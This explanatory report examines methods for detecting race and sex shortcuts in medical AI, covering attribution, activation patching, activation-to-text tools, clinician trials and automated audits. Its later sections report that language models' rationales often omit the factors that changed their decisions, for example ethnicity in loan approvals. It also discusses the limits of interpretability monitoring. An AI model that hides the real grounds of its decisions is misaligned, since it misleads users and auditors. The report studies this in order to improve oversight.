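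A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists judged the lungs and collarbones to be probable confounders. Collarbones appear at a different height in X-rays of patients in hospital beds than in X-rays of standing patients, and Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) report that the racial mix differed between the two kinds of X-ray in this dataset. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) also describes the X-ray view as a major contributor to race recognition.

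For some features in the wider study, the expert panel could see that the image had changed but couldn't say clearly how. The classifier's task was also to recognize race rather than disease, so the result shows that race is encoded but not that a model relies on it to predict disease.

Lang and colleagues found a clearer demographic proxy in a classifier that predicts low hemoglobin, a sign of anemia, from photographs of the eye. Thicker eyeliner made the classifier more likely to predict low hemoglobin. It also made the patient more likely to be classified as female, and low hemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age. A heat map could have highlighted the eyelid, but a clinician might have taken that for a sign of anemia.

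Another approach is to combine heat maps from many patients. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs on 10,000 chest X-rays. In 9,950 of them, the patient was either a woman with fluid or a man without it, so the network could classify nearly all of them correctly by using sex alone. They trained a second network on balanced data and a third to recognize sex.

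The researchers divided the X-rays into regions and ranked the regions by their importance to each network across 1,000 test images. If the first network relied on sex, its ranking should correlate with the sex network's ranking even after accounting for the balanced network's ranking. This correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one network design and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. It fell toward zero as the researchers made the training data more balanced.

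For the first design, a linear probe identified sex about equally well whether the training data were biased (AUC 0.92) or balanced (AUC 0.91). The combined heat maps therefore tracked reliance on sex better than the probe, which tested only whether sex was encoded. The heat maps also detected a signal that, according to the researchers, extends across much of the X-ray and may partly come from the shadow of breast tissue.

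This is the most promising result for diffuse shortcuts, but the researchers had planted an extreme shortcut. An auditor would also have to suspect a particular attribute, have labels for it and train two more networks. The researchers did not test the method on race, and because it assesses a network across many patients, a clinician can't use it to determine whether sex affected one patient's result.

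### When stand-ins share the credit

Medical records pose a difficulty because many variables can carry the same information. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model adds 12 points to the risk of patients whose records suggest they are Black. If the model gets this information only from the race field, that field has a Shapley value of 12.

Now suppose the developer removes the field, but insurance, neighborhood, language and clinic each carry the same information. Whichever of the four is added first contributes all 12 points, and the other three add nothing. Each comes first in a quarter of the orders, so each gets 12 ÷ 4 = 3 points. A blood test worth 5 points would then top the list, even though the four race-related features together contribute more than twice as much.

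An auditor could recover the 12 points by adding the four scores, but only if they knew which variables belong together. That would be difficult to know in clinical notes. Adam and colleagues found that clues to race remained in notes even after they deleted the most predictive words, and many of the remaining words might get small scores.

Removing one variable at a time can hide the influence completely. If any one of the four stand-ins is enough to produce the same prediction, removing insurance changes nothing because the other three remain. The same is true of each of the others, so all four get a score of zero.

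### Feature scores for language models

Researchers can also score the words or facts in a language model's prompt. Adebayo and colleagues tested only images, but they report that Bastings and colleagues ran a similar experiment on text classifiers in 2021. A method's success depended on the task, the planted cue and the data, so a method that finds one kind of cue may miss another.

Matton and colleagues removed one fact at a time from the prompt, which is in effect a simple attribution method for language models. Their experiments showed that income influenced GPT-4o's answers to the bake sale question, although income never appeared in its explanations. A feature score can therefore reveal an influence that the text leaves out, at least when the influential fact is explicit in the prompt.

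A more thorough method, an exact Shapley calculation, would require 1,024 versions of a question with ten facts, or 51,200 answers at the 50 per version that Matton and colleagues used. That may be practical for an audit of a few cases, but not for every patient.

A developer could also manipulate the scores to hide a model's reliance on race. Adebayo and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues (2020), among others, as evidence that explanations of this kind are easy to manipulate. A hospital should therefore not accept reassuring scores as proof without testing how the model's predictions respond to changed inputs.

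## Can reading a language model's internal activity reveal them?

Attribution methods score a model's inputs, such as the words in a note. Researchers with a copy of a language model can also examine the steps between the input and the answer. The model turns each word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them layer by layer. If a patient's race changes the answer, it must first change some of these numbers, whether or not the rationale mentions race.

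### What probing, patching and altering features can prove

A linear probe can show that a language model's activations encode race, as it can for an image model's features, but it cannot show that the model uses this information.

Activation patching tests for a causal effect by copying activations from one run into another:

1. Run the model on a note about a Black patient and save the activations.
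2. Run it on the same note with the patient described as white.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace the activations at one word and one layer with the saved ones.
4. Check whether the answer moves toward the one for the Black patient.

If it does, the copied activations affect the answer, because nothing else changed between the last two runs.

Researchers can also switch off or amplify a feature that a sparse autoencoder has found. Switching it off tests whether the model relies on it for a given answer, while amplifying it shows only how the model responds to an unusually strong signal. Ahsan and Wallace found that amplifying one race feature changed most answers, but switching off several had little effect on real notes. A small effect from switching features off does not rule out reliance on race, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

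A developer can apply patching or feature alteration to a single patient's note and see whether the model's answer changes. This is an advantage over the tests for image models, which compare many patients.

### Where one model represents gender

*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) applied patching to OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The researchers first had the model write 1,000 short descriptions of invented patients for each of two conditions. Women made up 98% of the invented patients with sarcoidosis, compared with about 64% of real American patients, and 94% of those with multiple sclerosis, compared with about 76%.

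The researchers then ran the sentence "The patient is Male", saved the activations at the word "Male" and copied them into runs that described patients. To find where this had the most effect, they calculated a score for each word and layer:

rewrite score = (probability of "Male" after patching − probability before) ÷ (1 − probability before)

If patching raised the probability from 2% to 51%, for example, the score would be 0.49 ÷ 0.98 = 0.5. The scores were highest at layer 18, near the middle of the model, on the last part of the condition's name. Copying the activations there at their original strength did not make the patients male, but copying them at double strength or more made the patient male in every description. The text remained fluent. In one example, Ms. Sarah Johnson, 42, became Mr. John Smith, 45, with the same three illnesses.

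The doubling weakens this result a little, because it creates a stronger signal than the original sentence did. In another experiment, without doubling, the researchers copied activations from the word "preeclampsia", a complication of pregnancy, into descriptions of colon cancer patients, which raised the share of women from 8% to 96%.

Amplifying activations from the word "prostate" also made the model treat patients as male. Outside medicine, it changed the model's pronoun from "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 test sentences with openings such as "The nurse was fired because". The name of a disease can therefore signal a patient's gender and influence the model's later processing, even when a note contains no gendered words.

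### Why race was harder to locate

OLMo also exaggerated racial patterns. It made 69% of sarcoidosis patients Black and 74% of hepatitis B patients Asian, compared with about 38% and 21% in American studies. Patching could change the patients' race at layer 4 and layers 18 to 20, but patching any single layer worked less well than it had for gender, even with amplification. Patching up to 11 neighboring layers at once worked better, so Ahsan and colleagues concluded that the model's information about race is more spread out.

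They then tested whether an inserted attribute would change a prediction. They gave the model 1,000 summaries of hospital stays by women with anxiety and asked whether each patient was at risk of depression. For the gender test, they replaced gendered words with "patient" before patching in "Male" or "Female". For the race test, they patched in "Black" or "White". The table shows how much more often the model predicted depression for the first group in each pair.

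| Comparison | Attribute patched in | Attribute stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 3.5 points (± 2.2) | 3.6 points |
| Black and white patients | 8.25 points (± 5.8) | 4.3 points |

The patched figures are averages over four wordings of the question, and their wide margins suggest that the wording matters. Patching gender had about the same effect as stating it, but patching race had almost twice the effect of stating it, perhaps because the researchers had doubled the activations. Both differences are in the same direction as real diagnosis rates, since doctors diagnose depression more often in women and, according to one study the paper cites, in Black adults. But the question was about one patient's hospital stay, so a model that answers from those rates is taking a shortcut.

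The paper includes eight excerpts from the model's answers, and none of them gives gender or race as a reason. With "Female" patched in, the model cited a patient's anxiety, alcohol withdrawal and eviction as signs of risk, but with "Male" patched in, it found "no direct indication" of risk. For one patient whose race the researchers had set to Black, it cited her anxiety and her interest in alternative medicine. Eight excerpts are too few to establish how often the model mentions gender or race, but they resemble the rationales that Ahsan and Wallace later obtained by amplifying a race feature.

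Patching also slightly changed the order of possible diagnoses. Across 500 lists, the average position of the correct diagnosis differed by 0.24 places between men and women in one case and by 0.08 places between Black and white patients in another. Both differences were statistically significant, but each comes from a single case.

### Names, places and stereotypes

*Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) offers a possible reason why race is spread out. The study used three open models of similar size: Qwen2.5-7B from China, Mistral-7B from France and Llama-3.1-8B from the United States. The models read sentences from real clinical notes and machine-written toxic statements about minority groups. Some of the clinical sentences stated the patient's race, while others only hinted at it through the patient's language or country of origin.

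The researchers trained probes to find a direction in the activations for each racial group. They then searched the last four layers for neurons, or individual units, whose output pushes the activations in one of these directions. To label each neuron, they listed the words it makes the model more likely to write.

The neurons reflected many associations with race. For Asian people, one Llama neuron promoted "China" and "Beijing", while another promoted surnames such as "Huang" and "Wang". A Qwen neuron for Black patients promoted "racism", "Harlem" and "segregation". Stated race and indirect hints also led to partly different sets of neurons. If a model represents race through labels, places, languages, names and stereotypes, changing one of them will leave the others unchanged.

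In the main clinical test, the models guessed a patient's race from a sentence that only hinted at it. Llama labeled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. The researchers tried to correct each model's most common error by making the neurons for the wrong race count against that answer, at five times their usual strength. The last column shows the results for neurons found from direct statements of race.

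| Model | Most common error | Share of all errors | Corrected by the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | White patient labeled Asian | 27 of 36 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | White patient labeled Black | 16 of 21 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | White patient labeled Asian | 395 of 413 | About 80% |

None of the models gave the original wrong answer after this intervention, but Mistral and Llama sometimes failed to give the right one. Intervening on neurons found from indirect hints removed only part of the original error. Stronger interventions damaged the models. At 20 times the usual strength, Qwen gave no usable answer in 63% of cases.

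These corrections are less impressive than they look because the patients in the test were all white and the prompt offered only three races, so suppressing one wrong race left only the right answer and one other. The neurons are also near the end of the network, where they may mainly affect which race the model names. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the same neurons influence the model's choice of diagnosis or treatment.

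Their most useful finding for an auditor may be that a neuron's activity is a poor guide to its influence. In Llama, the neurons linked to indirect hints of Asian identity were active whatever the patient's race, while those linked to direct statements pushed in the opposite direction. Yet changing the neurons linked to direct statements altered more answers, so an auditor who chose only the most active race neurons would have picked the less influential ones.

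### Obstacles to using these methods

All of these techniques require the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Ahsan and colleagues studied OLMo partly because they could not examine GPT-4's internals. A hospital that uses a commercial model through the developer's servers would likewise have to rely on the developer to run the tests.

The labels on features and neurons can also mislead in clinical text, as with Ahsan and Wallace's "white blood cell" features. One of the Qwen neurons that Hu and colleagues linked to Black people promotes both "Black" and the Chinese term for the color, so it might also respond to a note about black stools. Labels can also hide a racial cue. Russian was the language mentioned most often in white patients' clinical notes, so the neurons that tracked those patients had labels such as "Moscow" and "Soviet", which a search for racial terms would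 have missed.

Even a correctly labeled feature may also carry medical information. Ahsan and Wallace's race feature, for example, also responded to complications of pregnancy. If switching off such a feature changes a prediction about a pregnant patient, the change may come from removing a racial shortcut, relevant clinical evidence or both.

It is also unclear how far the findings apply to larger models. The medical experiments altered models with 2 billion to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The three models that Hu and colleagues compared are about the same size, but they made different errors and needed changes to different neurons, so a developer would probably have to repeat the search for each new model.

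### Translating activations into text

Newer tools describe activations in ordinary English, so nobody has to label thousands of features first. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one such tool at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives the activations for one word and writes a short description of them. The second reads only that description and tries to rebuild the original numbers. Training rewards both copies for reducing the error:

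reconstruction error = average squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations

The finished autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, where 0% would mean guessing the average every time. Their descriptions included facts about users that the models had inferred from context, such as gender or occupation.

One investigation closely resembles the search for a demographic shortcut, because the tool exposed a guess about the user that changed the model's answer. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from slight and misleading cues that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which prompts had been translated into English but their answers had been left in the original language.

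The researchers can also test whether the content of a description affects the model's output. They edit the description, use the second copy to turn both versions back into activations, and add the difference to the model's activations. When they changed "rabbit" and related words to "mouse" and its equivalents in a description of a half-finished poem, the model changed its rhyme to match about half the time. The same method could in principle test whether a patient's race affected a diagnosis, though an edit that left the diagnosis unchanged would be weak evidence that race had no effect.

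The main weakness is that the descriptions contain false details, because training rewards text that helps rebuild the activations, whether or not it is true. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred across neighboring words. False details are a particular problem for race. If a note mentions sickle cell disease, the description could call the patient African American only because that fits the theme.

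*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that false claims do not become rarer as training continues. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that with more training, descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behavior but also gained unsupported details. Chen's alternative training method slowed the growth of those details without losing the benefit.

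*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether the tools could be used to detect if a hint had misled a model, a problem much like the planted-hint experiments. Using several layers and words at once improved the results and reduced false claims. Performance rose early in training on all the tests but later fell on some.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes another tool, the activation oracle, which answers questions about a model's activations. An auditor could ask it what race the model attributes to a patient. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that such tools learn from examples with known answers, so they may be less reliable on unfamiliar material.

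For some of its monitoring, Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that these tools are useful for this purpose but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. They may become more necessary as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

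It is unclear whether anyone has tried these text tools on clinical tasks. Researchers could begin with the autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for open models and apply them to pairs of notes that differ only in the patient's race. If a description mentioned race, they would still have to change the activations and see whether the diagnosis changed.

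## Do clinicians notice a biased model when it explains itself?

A hospital that buys a commercial model usually can't inspect its activations, so the clinician who receives a biased prediction often has to catch it. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomized study, published by Jabbour and colleagues in *JAMA* in 2023, that tested whether such a review works.

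### Heat maps from deliberately biased models

Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was the cause. The first two cases came without AI advice and the next six with it. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the areas that had influenced the model, and 231 saw only its predictions.

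In three of the six cases, the advice came from a deliberately biased model. The trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists three versions of this model. One always rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over, and another always rated heart failure as likely in patients with a body-mass index of 30 or more. The third rated COPD as likely whenever a particular image filter had been applied to the X-ray. Only the age rule is a demographic shortcut, and the published summaries combine the results for all three versions.

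The table shows the clinicians' accuracy, as reported in AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

| Advice | Accuracy | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy (calculated before rounding), but Healthcare Dive reports that this was not statistically significant. They also added 1.5 points when the model was sound, so there is little sign that they specifically helped clinicians recognize the bias.

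The researchers had made the bias easy to see. For the age rule, the heat maps highlighted features such as low bone density instead of the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the model. Two thirds of the participants hadn't known that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, which may partly explain why that didn't happen. The participants were also fairly young and took the survey online. They weren't specialists in reading X-rays, so radiologists might do better.

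Heat maps may add little even when nobody has deliberately biased the model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

### Written rationales and wrong advice

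A written rationale should be easier to check than a heat map, because a clinician can compare its claims with the patient's record. It may also be more persuasive. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of explanation on 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays with AI advice, which was wrong 30% of the time. The advice came alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation or with both.

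When the advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with text and heat maps together. Text was especially misleading when its clinical details were mostly right but the diagnosis was wrong, with participants 10.1% more likely to agree with the model than when it gave no explanation. A demographic shortcut can easily create this situation, since the explanation can list true findings even when the patient's race or sex has changed the model's answer.

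Participants nevertheless liked the written explanations best. They judged the model to be 17% less accurate when it came with heat maps than when it came with text, although the same classifier produced the advice in both conditions. They were judging how convincing the text was, as were the physicians who rated chatbot answers for logical consistency.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step rationale. Radiologists who saw the rationale were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the bare diagnosis.

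The researchers conclude that step-by-step rationales help physicians catch the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. When the top diagnosis on that list was wrong, radiologists followed it in 63% to 80% of cases. With the rationale, they followed wrong advice in 30.4% of cases, about the same as with the diagnosis alone (25.0% to 30.6%).

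Part of the rationale's advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when it wrote out its steps and 15 when it didn't, and that one case could add up to five percentage points to a group's accuracy. The rationale still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but it had no significant advantage in an analysis limited to cases where the advice was right in every format or wrong in every format.

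References can make wrong advice more convincing too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions before and after seeing an AI answer with linked sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 cases, the physician had started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues didn't control how supportive the sources looked, so harder questions may explain some of the difference.

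### Does expertise, training or a warning help?

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* that expertise protected physicians. They showed photographs of skin conditions to 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. An image network made the diagnoses, and a separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote explanations for them, so the explanations could make a diagnosis sound reasonable but did not record how the network had reached it.

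When the network was wrong, the public's accuracy fell by 21.1 points with written explanations and 14.6 points with the bare prediction. Wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians, whichever type of explanation they saw. But the physicians diagnosed only 11.5% of cases correctly before seeing any advice, so wrong advice had few correct answers to overturn. Medical students doing the same task deferred to the AI more, which supports the researchers' view that expertise matters.

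The timing of the AI's answer also mattered. Among physicians who received written explanations, seeing the answer before forming their own opinion raised the share who were right only when the AI was right. The increase was 19 points, the largest for any type of explanation.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience gave less protection. Twenty-seven radiologists received suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

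Training in AI does not remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 AI-trained physicians diagnosed cases with help from a language model. Those who received some flawed recommendations scored 14.0 points lower, after adjustment, than those who received only correct ones. The trial included no untrained physicians, so training may still have reduced the harm. Further reasoning from the model may not help. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, misleading answers reduced the benefit physicians got from AI, and adding a chain of thought did not restore it.

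The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests giving users accurate expectations of a system and countering their mental shortcuts. A trial registered as *Mitigating automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning using behavioral nudges* (ClinicalTrials.Veeva) tests this approach by showing physicians information about the model's general accuracy and a color-coded confidence signal for each case.

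A confidence signal could help with cases that are difficult for the model, but it may not reveal a shortcut, because a model that relies on one can still be very confident. A general warning may also be too vague. In Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed study, a warning led participants to reject the faulty network only when they also saw concept scores.

These experiments on written explanations tested whether clinicians resist wrong advice, not whether they notice that a rationale leaves out race or sex. Resisting wrong advice is easier in one respect, because a clinician can sometimes recognize a wrong diagnosis from the patient's findings alone.

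### The same advice for a white man and a Black woman

Physicians might also use AI advice differently depending on the patient. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 American physicians a video of an actor describing chest pain. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, and both actors followed the same script. The physicians answered four questions about triage, risk and treatment, then could revise each answer after receiving advice from GPT-4.

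| Patient in the video | Correct before advice | Correct after advice | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% | 18 points |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% | 18 points |

The advice improved both groups' answers about equally, so the gap between them barely changed, from about 16 points to 15. The gap favored the Black woman. Goh and colleagues did not reproduce the bias that an earlier study with the same videos had found in physicians' answers, and they suggest that physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching.

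The study doesn't show that physicians can correct for a biased model, because the model wasn't biased. For the first two questions, everyone received the same prewritten advice. Goh and colleagues had also checked that GPT-4's suggestions for this case stayed similar when the patient's stated race or gender was changed.

The single vignette limits the result further. Much of the improvement came from one triage question, which only 12% of physicians in each group had answered correctly at first. The advice might have affected the two groups differently in a case where physicians started out nearly right, or where a stereotype suggested a particular disease. The two actors differed in race and sex, so the study can't separate those effects. With 25 physicians in each group, it could easily have missed a modest difference in how much the groups improved.

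Xu, Hu and colleagues tested more cases and compared patients with light and dark skin. AI advice reduced the gap in physicians' accuracy from about 4.6 points to 2.9, though neither gap was statistically significant. They had trained the network to perform similarly on both groups, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a biased network. They cite work by Groh and colleagues in which a less accurate AI system widened the gap.

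### One patient is not enough

Even an attentive clinician may be unable to detect a model's bias from a few cases. Pneumonia is a reasonable diagnosis for an 82-year-old with respiratory failure. Jabbour and colleagues' model was biased because it suggested pneumonia for every patient that old, but each clinician saw only three cases with biased advice.

Suppose a model misses a disease in 10% of sick men and 20% of sick women. When it misses the disease in a woman, the clinician can't tell whether her sex was the reason, because half of those misses would have happened even at the men's rate. An ordinary statistical test would need about 200 sick men and 200 sick women to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one patient in ten has the disease, that means following about 4,000 patients until their true diagnoses are known.

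A clinician could instead change the patient's sex in the note and rerun the model, but a single changed answer may be due to chance. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* therefore recommends looking for systematic bias in explanations that summarize a model's behavior across patients, alongside measures of how fairly the model treats different groups.

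The planted heat maps were an exception, because the highlighted bones made the model's fault visible in a single patient's case. Clinicians' accuracy still hardly recovered, so showing them evidence of a fault does not guarantee that they will use it.

### What a reader can catch

Rationales can still help clinicians find other faults, such as a cited symptom that isn't in the record or a source that doesn't support the claim attached to it. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians who found that the sources did not support a wrong answer nearly always kept their own correct answer. Kayser and colleagues found that text and heat maps together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over advice alone when correct advice came with a good explanation and wrong advice with a poor one. In Xu, Hu and colleagues' study, written explanations also made physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely.

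But clinicians do not always act on such errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis despite containing errors. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the step-by-step rationale was wrong (94.0%) than when it was right (90.8%). Following the advice did no harm in those cases, but the result suggests that the radiologists did not rely much on the rationale to judge the diagnosis.

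A rationale can also state a stereotype openly. When Claude suggested sarcoidosis in a young Black patient "based on demographics", a reader could see that race might have influenced the diagnosis and question it. None of the experiments on written explanations included a stereotype this explicit, so they don't show how often clinicians would object to one.

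## Which audits find a shortcut that the rationale leaves out, and are they used?

Unlike a clinician, who sees one patient at a time, an auditor can run a model on thousands of cases and compare what changed its answers with what its rationales cite. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this comparison for language models in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. Their method works without access to a model's internals or a preset list of factors to test. They tried it on hiring, loans and university admissions rather than medicine, but hospitals could adapt most of it.

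### An automated search for hidden influences

The audit has five steps:

1. Propose factors. Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones. A language model, OpenAI's o3, reads three from each group and suggests factors that might influence a decision. It does not see the tested model's answers.
2. Drop factors that the model cites routinely. The tested model decides on the original applications and writes out its reasoning. If more than 30% of these reasoning traces cite a factor as a reason, the audit drops that factor.
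3. Write paired inputs. Another language model writes two versions of each application, one that adds or strengthens the factor and one that removes it. A checking model rejects factors whose edits also change something else. It rejected 42% of the candidates.
4. Test the flips. The tested model decides once on each version, and the audit checks whether the flips favor one version.
5. Drop factors that the model cites when its answer flips. The cutoff is again 30%, and a citation in the reasoning for either version counts.

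The audit reports the remaining factors that have a statistically significant effect. To save money, it starts with about 200 applications and adds more in stages, dropping factors that are unlikely to reach significance.

Step 4 uses McNemar's test, which compares the number of flips in each direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor writes 2,500 pairs of emergency notes that differ only in the patient's race. In 120 pairs, the model recommends urgent care only for the white patient, and in 60 pairs only for the Black patient. It gives the same answer in the other 2,320. Then

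effect = (120 − 60) ÷ 2,500 = 2.4 percentage points

test statistic = (120 − 60)² ÷ (120 + 60) = 3,600 ÷ 180 = 20

If race had no effect, a statistic this large would occur about eight times in a million. An auditor who tests 100 factors needs a higher threshold than usual, but still only about 12. If the 180 flips had split 95 to 85, the flip rate would be the same, but the statistic would be only about 0.6.

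The auditor then reads the rationales for the 180 flips and reports race as a hidden influence if 54 or fewer cite it. This rule can be wrong because some of the flips are random. If race pushes answers in only one direction and random flips go equally both ways, about 120 of the 180 flips are random and race caused only 60. All 54 citations could be among those 60. The rationales would then cite race for 90% of the answers that race changed, and the auditor would still call the influence hidden. The rule can also miss a hidden influence. If the rationales cite a factor in 31% of flips, the auditor does not report it, even if race or another factor changed the answer in the other 69% and the rationales left it out.

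### What the audit found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Alibaba. The table shows how many of the seven had at least one hidden influence of each kind.

| Task | Applications | Gender | Race or ethnicity | Other hidden influences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 | 5 | Spanish ability (1 model) |
| Loans | 2,500 | 5 | 2 | English proficiency (3), formal tone (2), religion (1) |
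| Admissions | 1,500 | 3 | 4 | None |

The gender effects all favored women, and the race effects all favored the minority group. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, with a median of 3.1. The researchers use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair.

One of the two largest effects was that of ethnicity on Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. In one application, a 55-year-old janitor in Dayton, Ohio, reported an annual income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model rejected the loan, describing the income as exceptionally high for a janitor and raising the possibility of fraud. When it described him as African American, the model approved the loan and described the income as strong. A loan officer who saw only the rejection would probably find it sensible.

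Claude's reasoning cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the flips. Random flips can't explain this low rate. The effect size and significance level imply roughly 150 flips, about 90 more in one direction than the other. Even if every citation fell among those 90, Claude would have disclosed ethnicity in only about 3% of the answers that ethnicity changed. The evidence on religion is weaker. Claude cited religion in 12.4% of flips, but by the same calculation it could have disclosed religion in almost half of the answers that religion changed.

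The models did cite many other factors. The audit dropped 97% of the proposed factors for Alibaba's QwQ-32B on loans, and 87% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast on admissions, because the models cited them. When a listed factor had no reported effect in a particular model, the paper gives citation as the reason in 83% of cases, but its printed results give that reason for only 40 of 131. In the rest, the factor had no significant effect or o3 had not proposed it for that model. The discrepancy affects estimates of how often models disclose factors, but not the hidden influences that the audit reported.

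A rationale that cites a factor doesn't show that the factor affected the answer either, because step 2 drops factors before testing them. The audit therefore finds factors that changed the answer without appearing in the rationale, but it can't measure how often rationales cite factors that didn't change it.

Grok cited demographics much more often than the other models. It cited one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary reasoning traces, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But some of these citations were dismissals, such as a statement that an applicant's background was irrelevant to the loan. The audit counts dismissals as citations, so it could miss a model whose rationale dismisses race but whose decision depends on it. Such a rationale would be worse for a clinician than one that did not mention race.

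To check the audit, the researchers instructed a Google model to favor or penalize certain applicants, either secretly or openly. The audit found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 that the model stated. It missed the other six because the model that detects citations counted ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the factor. That detector matched human labels on 84% of a sample of 100, and it more often found citations that people did not see than missed ones they did, so the audit is more likely to miss a hidden influence than to report one that isn't there.

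The confidence intervals for 17 of the paper's 52 reported effects include zero, although every effect passed a strict significance test. This is probably not cause for alarm, because the intervals come from a formula for two unrelated groups, which ignores the pairing and makes them wider than they need to be.

### What a medical version would need

The edits would have to leave the correct answer unchanged, which is harder in medicine than in a loan application. If an auditor changes a man with lower abdominal pain into a 25-year-old woman, an ectopic pregnancy becomes possible and a more urgent rating may be correct. Clinicians would need to choose cases where both versions have the same right answer, as they did for the study of sex bias in diagnosis. They would also need to review the edits, since a language model might change "he" to "she" and leave an enlarged prostate in the history.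 The loan audit also produced some odd combinations, such as an applicant named Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation.

Clinicians should also add factors, because the audit can test only those that a person or model proposes. A general language model might propose race and sex but omit the need for an interpreter or a history of missed appointments. Arcuschin and colleagues designed the software to accept such additions. They also suggest replacing the yes-or-no decision with another measure where necessary, such as a score for the quality of an answer. For triage, the auditor could count how often each version receives the more urgent rating.

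A medical audit would also need a noise floor so that the auditor can tell which answers the factor changed before calculating a mention rate. In the invented example, the auditor could run both versions of the 180 flipped cases another 20 times each, which would take 7,200 answers, and then read the rationales only for cases where the answers clearly differed between versions. This would remove most of the random flips, though it would miss cases where race has an effect but happened not to cause a flip the first time.

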